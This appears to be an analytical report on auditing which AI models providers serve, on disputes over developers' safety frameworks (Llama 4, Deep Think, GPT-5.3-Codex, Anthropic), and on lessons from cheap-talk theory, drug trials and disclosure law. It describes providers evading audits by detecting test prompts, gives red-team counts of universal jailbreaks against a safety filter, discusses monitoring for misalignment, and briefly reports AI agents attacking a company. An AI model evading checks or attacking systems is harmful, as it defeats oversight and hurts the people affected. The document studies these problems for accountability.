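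To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that return more than one answer. The auditor samples each of these 50 times for a baseline, then three times at each later check. One prompt would not be enough, because when two answers are equally likely, three samples all match a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), which would make the tie look broken when it isn't. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over five prompts.

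The table compares the methods on models that the researchers altered slightly, for instance with a little extra training. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The border-input figure comes from later experiments with more models and is only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Method | What the provider must return | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
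|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Both cheap methods have found changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so most of the 37 remain unexplained. At least one looks harmless. The tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial edit to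 the software that splits text into tokens.

Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of the eight matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving the new one.

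A sensitive test can detect changes that customers may not care about. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit meant to flag only real substitutions. The audit flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of models whose temperature the provider had adjusted slightly, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort (how long it works before answering) had changed. Published false-alarm rates can leave such cases out. For example, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) defines a false alarm as the rejection of an endpoint that serves the right model with the reference settings.

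### What these tests miss

A provider can cheat by detecting test prompts and treating them differently. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends known benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A prompt containing only "x", sent every hour, would be even easier to spot. Chauvin and colleagues reply that special treatment of test prompts risks creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt a provider more than an undisclosed update would. These risks may deter a large company, but they don't make the test any harder to evade.

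Providers can also make testing more expensive without meaning to. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out one-token requests there. It did not set this minimum on its own service, and there is no evidence that the change was aimed at monitoring.

For safety, the most serious gap in these tests is that they can miss changes that affect only rare prompts. Retraining a model tends to alter its answers on all subjects. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained a model on computer code and could detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. But if a provider switches off a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the model will still answer "x" and continue any encyclopaedia article exactly as before. To detect the change, an auditor would have to ask about nerve agents repeatedly, and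 many providers would suspend an account that did so.

With a closed model, nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy to compare with. Outsiders can check a reseller against the developer's official service, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did with three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. But outsiders can compare the official service only with its own earlier answers, so monitoring that began on launch day would not detect that the developer had tested one model and launched another.

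Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to report what outsiders cannot observe. Developers would have to run a new safety evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, update their documentation after a measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts, and log a notice of any change to a component such as a filter, system prompt or routing rule. The notice requirement covers the nerve-agent filter, but it relies on the developer to report honestly. The thresholds are only illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts and let answers to other prompts drift.

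### Contracts that restrict testing

A test is of limited use if customers aren't allowed to run it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score for disclosure of the nine, explicitly prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit customers from using the service to build competing products, in language broad enough that it might cover benchmarking.

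Whether it does is uncertain, and "six of nine" combines one clear prohibition with five possible ones. In the paper's example of enforcement, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, reportedly in part over concerns about benchmarking. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Such a clause might still deter a researcher without a legal department.

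The proposed remedy is a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The notice would have to come after the test, because a provider that knew in advance could prepare for it.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard variant

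In April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An Elo score is a rating calculated from such contests. This score put the model second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version that earned it was tuned for conversation and was not the model whose weights Meta had released.

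LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. The Llama 4 variant wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The newsletter AI News reported that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

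Meta labelled the variant "experimental" in both the announcement and the model's name on the leaderboard, and LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not say that the result did not apply to the model people could download. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

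The variant was one of many that Meta tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on LMArena's main leaderboard and 16 more on its image leaderboard. Testing many versions privately is normal in development, but it lets a company choose from many scores to quote.

The Llama 4 score measured popularity, not safety, but a developer could also submit a different version from the one it releases for a safety test. LMArena could check Llama 4 because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run it. With a closed model, LMArena would have had only the version the developer chose to provide.

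## Cases in which developers' safety statements diverged or were disputed

### Google's Deep Think update

Ten months after the Llama 4 release, Google faced a similar question about safety tests. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. According to Gallagher, the upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, while the standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project therefore asked Google whether it had published any.

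A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run further evaluations, which showed the model was "safe to launch". A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the upgrade. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google answered questions about it by citing tests of its predecessor.

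*Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) gives some support for this, describing the Deep Think upgrade as "the technical foundation for this new model". But two products can share a foundation without having the same weights, and the article does not say which weights Deep Think used on 12 February. The increase in the score doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares the standard model with a mode that reasons for longer, and longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the weights.

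Google's first answer was inadequate even if it was accurate. The pledge applies when performance rises, whatever the cause, so a much more capable mode needs new tests even if it runs on old weights. The later claim about additional evaluations is a better answer, because the pledge, as Gallagher describes it, requires Google to run evaluations but not necessarily to publish them. Readers must still take Google's word for what it tested and found. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025. If that is correct, Google did not add the February evaluations to that card.

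Google could have added them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update its cards, for example with new evaluations. Google had also published a separate card in August 2025 for an earlier Deep Think, which ran on Gemini 2.5. The dispute is about the fourth of the five questions, whether the report describes the system in use, and the public evidence does not answer it. Google could have answered it with one line naming the snapshot behind Deep Think before and after the upgrade.

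### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, a week before the Deep Think upgrade, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. OpenAI was therefore "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

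For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. The table column that lists these requirements attaches no further condition to the misalignment safeguards.

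Near the end of the card, OpenAI said that it monitored its own staff's Codex sessions asynchronously, so it could not reliably stop a harmful action as it happened. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. In a note, it then said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability.

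The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the group is right, OpenAI may also have broken California's new law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

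### What the framework required

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the relevant row of the table, but in the column that describes risks. That column lists two risks, that criminals could use the model to carry out more attacks and that a model that also has long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's monitoring. Misalignment safeguards address only the second risk, and OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so one can argue that they apply only when that risk exists.

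However, another table in the framework makes OpenAI's reading less plausible. It covers abilities that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy. For that ability, the listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if the model has High capability in any tracked category. The framework therefore already had a rule for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes the line in the cybersecurity row largely a repeat of that rule, while the critics' reading makes it an additional, stricter rule for models that are good at hacking. This is not conclusive, because OpenAI describes the responses in the other table only as "potential", and policy documents often contain repetition. The critics' reading is more natural, but the wording is less clear than they suggest.

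Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the exemption applies only if the model lacks long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove it, and that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

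The system card partly supports the critics on this point. In it, OpenAI concedes that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. It also credits the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" on hacking challenges. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it produce new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. This doesn't prove that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, because the government's experts may have been directing the work.

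OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not measure properly. Making the same cautious assumption about autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not yet have.

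The case exposes a limitation of the first of the five questions, whether the document is unchanged. OpenAI changed the framework's stated meaning through a note in another document without altering the framework's text, so a hash of the framework would have been the same before and after. Anyone who read only the framework would still think the safeguards were mandatory. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions, but the collection Zhu assembled, which includes documents from as late as July 2026, contains no labelled version of the framework after the one from April 2025.

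xAI defended a release in a similar way when it argued that its limit on lying did not apply to a model for coding. The text that Zhu reproduces from xAI's framework of December 2025, four months after that release, still applied the limit to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. When a company explains an exemption only once it has a product to release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had always intended the exemption. In OpenAI's favour, it published its note on the day of the release, before anyone had complained, and disclosed the weakness in its monitoring in the same section.

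The office of California's Attorney General told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The same safeguard came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The attack cannot settle what the framework required in February, but it made it much more urgent to know whether those safeguards were in place.

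### Tests of a safeguard with earlier models

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI also disclosed a mismatch between the tested system and the released one. Between December 2025 and January 2026, testers hired by the company spent 3,526 hours attacking its Safety Reasoner, a filter that reads conversations and decides whether to block them. They submitted 21 candidate *universal jailbreaks*, methods for getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and six worked on every example. In a separate exercise, they found 132 cases in which the filter failed to block something it should have.

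The testers used only models earlier than GPT-5.3-Codex, beginning with GPT-5.2-thinking and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI changed the filter's configuration several times during the tests and later revised the policy that determined what counted as a failure. It disclosed all this in the card and said that newer models might change some results, "but likely not significantly".

Readers may doubt that last judgement, but they can at least see what OpenAI tested and how it differed from the product. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards, using GPT-5.3-Codex itself. In about ten hours, it developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. Google could have described the tests behind Deep Think as OpenAI did, even if it had to reuse results from an older model.

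### Anthropic's two frameworks

In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's coding model, critics held a company to a detailed public policy. Anthropic has separated its detailed policy from the document it offers as proof of legal compliance. On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's law took effect, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and "other regulatory requirements". The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic had published since 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

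Gallagher argues that Anthropic's legally binding compliance framework is much vaguer than its voluntary promises. She says the framework defines tiers of risk but does not bind Anthropic to any particular safeguard when a model reaches one. She concludes that Anthropic treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

There may have been a different motive. If every promise in an ambitious policy became legally enforceable, a company would have a reason to promise less, so keeping the voluntary policy separate could protect its ambition. However, two months after announcing the compliance framework, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, so the separation did not protect that promise. Under the version of the policy that made this change, Anthropic will use separate documents to address legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" the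 policy.

Anthropic was not equivocating, since it published two documents under different names and explained what each was for, but readers could still confuse them. A customer who reads a strong promise in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and knows that California requires developers to follow their frameworks might assume that the law backs the promise. Anthropic made that mistake easier by saying in its announcement that the law ensured "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". In context, the phrase refers to transparency practices such as publishing a framework and system cards, but a casual reader could take it to cover the safety pledges too.

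### The missing versions

More seriously, outsiders cannot check the compliance framework's changelog, because the three earlier versions are missing from the restricted portal that hosts it. Zhu reproduces the changelog, which gives the following history.

| Version | Date | Changes that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Risk tiers in all four categories; first tiers for harmful manipulation |
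| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research; threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; terminology |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research again, to match version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*; terminology |

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the point at which it considers a model dangerous because the model can do AI research by itself. Anthropic changed the threshold in June and again in July, and may also have changed it in March, when it revised all the tiers. The stated reasons are that the new text would "better reflect the underlying threat model" and match the voluntary policy. Readers cannot tell from these reasons whether a model must now be more or less capable to cross the threshold. They would need the earlier texts to compare.

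The earlier versions were not on the portal when Zhu collected the documents. Zhu describes them as withdrawn. Anthropic may have removed them deliberately, or the portal may show only the current file. Either way, readers cannot use the portal to compare versions and answer the first question, whether the document is unchanged. Anthropic could fix this by putting the three files back.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised plans for security audits. It expected these to include independent validation of its threat modelling, an audit of a sample of its controls, and tests by well-known experts in breaking into systems. Anthropic dropped this passage in version 3.0. The nearest counterpart Zhu found is the compliance framework's statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

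Zhu first classified the audit pledge as removed, then reclassified it as moved after three further coding runs all matched it to this sentence. Either description is defensible, because the new sentence keeps the general idea of independent review but omits the sample audit and the requirements for the testers. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not mention the move, so someone looking for the pledge would have had to search a document with a different name.

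### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI adopted the same arrangement five months after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that this document, not the *Preparedness Framework*, is the company's official framework under California's law. It also acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore count under the legal framework but fall short of severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI judged a model capable of contributing to such an accident, a statement that the model "poses no risk of severe harm" could be true under the *Preparedness Framework*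 but mislead readers of the legal framework, unless OpenAI said which definition it was using.

The legal framework also differs from the *Preparedness Framework* on the safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Its second tier for cyber risk repeats the definition of High capability almost word for word. But in the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that suit the model and its use, without tying particular safeguards to particular tiers. The line requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment remains only in the *Preparedness Framework*. The change may have had nothing to do with the dispute, since a short document written for several legal systems will be more general. Still, critics could not cite an equivalent line to make the same accusation under the legal framework.

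For European purposes, the legal framework is only a public summary of OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework, which goes to the AI Office. OpenAI tells readers that it is a summary, but only the AI Office can judge whether it is fair and whether it omits anything material.

### How the disputes came to light

None of these cases proves that a developer knowingly gave a regulator one text and the public a conflicting one. Proving that would require the regulator's copy, and nobody in these disputes produced a confidential filing. Critics compared OpenAI's card with its framework, and Google's answers with its next release. Zhu compared Anthropic's changelog with the files on its portal. Outsiders could see all of this evidence, though some of it required access to the portal. A conflict between a public document and a confidential one would leave no such evidence, so the lack of a proven case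 is little reason to think it hasn't happened.

The cases also don't show how common such problems are. The Midas Project made or publicised the accusations against Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it also criticised Anthropic's two frameworks, so the cases, like its Watchtower list, are not a representative sample. The number of known cases also depends on how much companies disclose. OpenAI's critics relied on the company's own admission that its monitoring fell short, which Gallagher places on page 29 of its safety report. The accusation would have been much harder to make if OpenAI had left that passage out, so counting accusations could make a candid developer look worse than a secretive one.

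Intent is even harder to establish because the published documents are consistent with two explanations. OpenAI may have drafted its table badly in April 2025 and noticed only when a model reached the threshold, as it says, or it may have found the requirement inconvenient and looked for a way around it. Drafts of the table or messages from the weeks before the release could show which is right, but outsiders cannot obtain them.

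## The theory of addressing several audiences, and the record of medicine and finance

Outsiders rarely see the messages in which a company decides what to say, but they can work out when misleading an audience would benefit the company. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses how one informed speaker addresses two audiences that want to know the same thing. In the paper, *cheap talk* means statements that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified, such as an unsupported assurance that a model is safe.

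### One statement or two

Suppose a developer knows whether its model's risk is low or high, but its regulator and customers do not. The developer gains 2 if the regulator believes the risk is low, whether or not this is true. If customers believe the risk is low, the developer gains 1 when they are right but loses 3 when they are wrong, for instance because an accident leads to lawsuits. It gets 0 from any audience that believes the risk is high.

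In private, the developer always tells the regulator "low", and the regulator knows this, so it learns nothing. Customers can trust what they hear in private, because a developer with a high-risk model would lose 3 by lying to them.

Suppose the developer has to make one public statement to both audiences. If the risk is high, saying "low" gives it 2 − 3 = −1, while telling the truth gives it 0. If the risk is low, telling the truth gives it 2 + 1 = 3. The developer is therefore honest in both cases, and the regulator learns something it could not have learned from a private statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*.

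But if the regulator's belief is worth 4 instead of 2, a public lie gains the developer 4 − 3 = 1, so it will say "low" whatever the risk. The regulator is no worse off, since it learned nothing in private either, but customers lose an honest account, an effect called *subversion*. The same may happen to a letter of recommendation if the writer knows that the candidate will read it.

The table shows how much the developer gains by telling the truth instead of lying.

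| Value of the regulator's belief | Actual risk | Regulator alone | Customers alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | High | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 4 | Low | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| 4 | High | −4 | +3 | −1 |

An audience can believe the developer only if neither the low-risk nor the high-risk figure is negative. For each risk level, the public figure is the sum of the two private ones. So if the developer would be honest with each audience in private, it would also be honest in public, but it could be honest in public even if it wouldn't be honest with both audiences in private.

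A public statement to two audiences can be honest even when a private statement to either would not be. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants a high credit rating and low wage demands, so it is tempted to exaggerate its profits to lenders and understate them to workers. Similarly, an AI developer may want investors to think its model is powerful and a regulator to think it is weak. Suppose investors' belief that the model is powerful is worth 5 to the developer if true and 1 if false, while the regulator's belief that it is weak is worth 3 either way. In private, the developer would tell investors that the model is powerful and the regulator that it is weak, whatever the truth. In public, it must tell both the same thing. If the model is powerful, the developer gains 5 by telling the truth and 3 by lying. If the model is weak, it gains 3 by telling the truth and 1 by lying.

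Requiring a single statement can therefore make disclosure better or worse, depending on how much the developer has at stake with each audience, which outsiders can only estimate. A regulator that can block a release may matter more to a developer than its customers do, and a single statement is most likely to fail in that case.

Penalties for lying change the calculation by making the lie itself costly. In the example with a stake of 4, it would take an expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) of just over 1 to deter the public lie and just over 4 to deter the private lie to the regulator. A smaller penalty can therefore deter lying when a company makes a single public statement, which is a better argument for such statements than the hope that publicity alone will make companies honest. Another option is to change the stakes themselves, as an experiment in India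 did by changing who paid pollution auditors.

### Staying inscrutable

A developer may also prefer to tell nobody. Suppose that, without information, the regulator treats the model as low-risk and customers treat it as high-risk. With the original stakes, silence earns the developer 2 for certain, while an honest public statement earns 3 if the risk is low and 0 if it is high. A developer that must choose before testing its model would therefore prefer silence unless it thought the chance of low risk was more than two thirds. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and says nothing, because both will stay as long as neither knows who will get it.

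The model leaves out reputation and allows only two levels of risk. Farrell and Gibbons note that with three levels, a public statement can be partly informative, so discipline and subversion become harder to distinguish. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, also finds three-level cases in which the speaker can be believed in private but not at all in public.

In a laboratory game, Battaglini and Makarov (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*) found that speakers passed on more information when honesty was possible in theory, and that adding a second audience changed what they told the first. This gives some support to the idea that audiences affect one another, but it can't be used to estimate how large the stakes are for an AI company.

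### Why silence should be bad news

A developer that cannot lie, because readers can check its claims, can still say nothing. In 1981 two economists separately argued that silence would not help it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box "at least six apples" only if that is true. Buyers should conclude that the box contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". They should assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

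The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards is spread evenly across developers from 0% to 40%, and at first only developers below 4% publish their result. The silent developers then average 22%. A developer at 15% publishes so that readers won't assume 22%, and so does every other developer below 22%. The average among the silent rises to 31%, which gives those between 22% and 31% a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates this process, called *unravelling*, with students who choose whether to reveal their grades.

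This argument assumes that readers know the developer has a result. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) explicitly assumes that a buyer can verify both the product information and the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this assumption extreme. If disclosure did work this way, a law against lying would be enough, and nobody would need a law requiring disclosure.

Milgrom also considers a salesman who has N pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the best k, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. Selective reporting therefore need not fool readers who know how many results there were. For example, readers who knew how many unreleased models Meta had tried on LMArena could have discounted the score it quoted for Llama 4.

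### When nobody knows whether a test exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business. Smith works through one answer, which is that managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no news, so they assume something in between. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and be taken for managers who have no information.

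To see how much this allows a developer to hide, suppose that safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and that there is a probability p that the developer ran no test. Tested developers publish if their score is above some threshold T. A developer exactly at T must be indifferent, so T has to equal the average score that readers expect behind a silence. That average combines untested models, which average 50, with hidden results, which average T/2. Solving Smith's equation for this case gives

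T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

| Chance that the developer ran no test | Developers stay silent if they score below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 (everyone publishes) |
| 1% | 9 |
| 25% | 33 |
| 50% | 41 |

If a quarter of developers run no test, a third of the rest can hide their results. Half of the silent developers are then untested and the other half are hiding scores that average about 17, but readers assign a score of 33 to every silent developer. Even a 1% chance that there was no test lets developers hide the worst 9% of results.

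Harm from disclosure has a similar effect, even if everyone knows the result exists. If publishing gives away secrets worth c points, readers can no longer assume that a silent developer has the worst possible score. With the same evenly spread scores, developers scoring below 2c stay silent, so if c is 10, the bottom fifth don't publish. Trade secrets and dangerous details are real reasons not to publish, but a developer with a bad result can cite them too.

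These models predict more concealment than occurs. Smith notes that managers often announce bad news, partly to build a reputation for candour and partly because investors may sue if they don't. OpenAI similarly admitted that its internal monitoring was inadequate. Still, the models show that outsiders need to know whether a result exists in order to interpret silence about it. Announcing tests in advance would give them this information.

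### What drug companies told the regulator and the journals

Drug testing is one of the few fields in which researchers have systematically compared confidential and public accounts. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it can be more selective about what it sends to medical journals. In 2008 a group led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA and journal records for twelve antidepressants.

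The companies had run 74 trials with 12,564 patients. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the FDA judged 38 of these positive, and journals published all but one of them. The companies left 23 trials unpublished, so the other 22 must have been among the 36 that the FDA had not judged positive. The follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, counts 37 of the older trials as unsuccessful rather than 36, and only four of them as reported in agreement with the FDA. That leaves ten or eleven, depending on which total is used, that journals published in a way that conflicted with the FDA's conclusion. A doctor who relied on journals would have found 51 trials, more than nine in ten of them apparently successful, while the FDA had judged only about half of all 74 positive.

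This made the drugs look more effective than they were. Researchers measure a drug's advantage over placebo as an *effect size*, the difference between the two groups' average improvement divided by the typical spread among patients. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's data.

Missing trials were only part of the problem. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows that the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published articles. The manufacturer had published all its trials, so the articles must have reported results selectively. A complete list of safety tests would likewise not guarantee that a developer described each one fairly.

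In a 2022 study, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials reported in agreement with the FDA | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
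| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Six of the other eight unsuccessful trials were never published. A single article covered the remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine. It pooled their patients and handled dropouts with a different statistical method from the primary one, which produced a statistically significant positive result. The article also reported the trials' separate results, starting on the fifth page of the results section, so this was closer to a misleading summary than to equivocation.

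Reporting had clearly improved, but it is uncertain by how much. All eight badly reported trials involved just two of the four drugs, so a few companies' decisions account for the whole figure. The inflation also depends on which doses are included, and it fell to about zero when Turner and colleagues counted only those the FDA had unambiguously approved.

### What trial registration changed

The rules had changed between the two groups of drugs. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2005, registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and extended the register to cover results.

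Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major role, but they point out that lawsuits and critical studies had drawn attention to antidepressants in particular. The government has enforced the law weakly and, by the time of their study, had failed to collect more than $5 billion in potential fines. The journals' requirement may have worked better because editors could refuse a paper without losing anything themselves.

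A register also lets readers check whether researchers reported what they had planned to measure. Researchers testing a heart drug, for example, might register deaths after one year as their main outcome. If deaths don't fall but hospital visits do, they may be tempted to present hospital visits as the main result, even though some outcomes will look good by chance when a trial measures enough of them.

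In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how often this happened at five leading medical journals. They compared all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with their plans, using a protocol from before the trial where they could find one and the register entry otherwise. They counted declared changes as correct, since researchers can have good reasons to change a plan.

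The articles correctly reported only 76% of planned main outcomes as main outcomes and only 55% of planned secondary outcomes as secondary. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy that called for a correction. That figure is high because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count, and it doesn't mean that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion.

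For one trial, the group found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from the same period. This is close to equivocation, even if no one intended it. A reader who checked the article against any one of these records would not know that the others differed.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that any interested reader could compare the documents, but each comparison had taken the group between one and seven hours.

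Registration made switched outcomes detectable, but someone still had to look for them, and someone with authority had to act on the findings. The study has no comparison group from before registration, so it can't show whether switching became less common. It does suggest that AI developers' silent revisions are not unusual, since prestigious journals that had publicly committed to clear reporting standards also let most undeclared changes through.

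### The US rule against selective disclosure

Finance offers a more direct test of requiring companies to tell everyone the same thing. In the 1990s, American companies often gave favoured analysts and large investors early information about their earnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission banned this in 2000 with Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure". A company that deliberately gives important non-public information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish the information at the same time. If it discloses such information by accident, it must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours.

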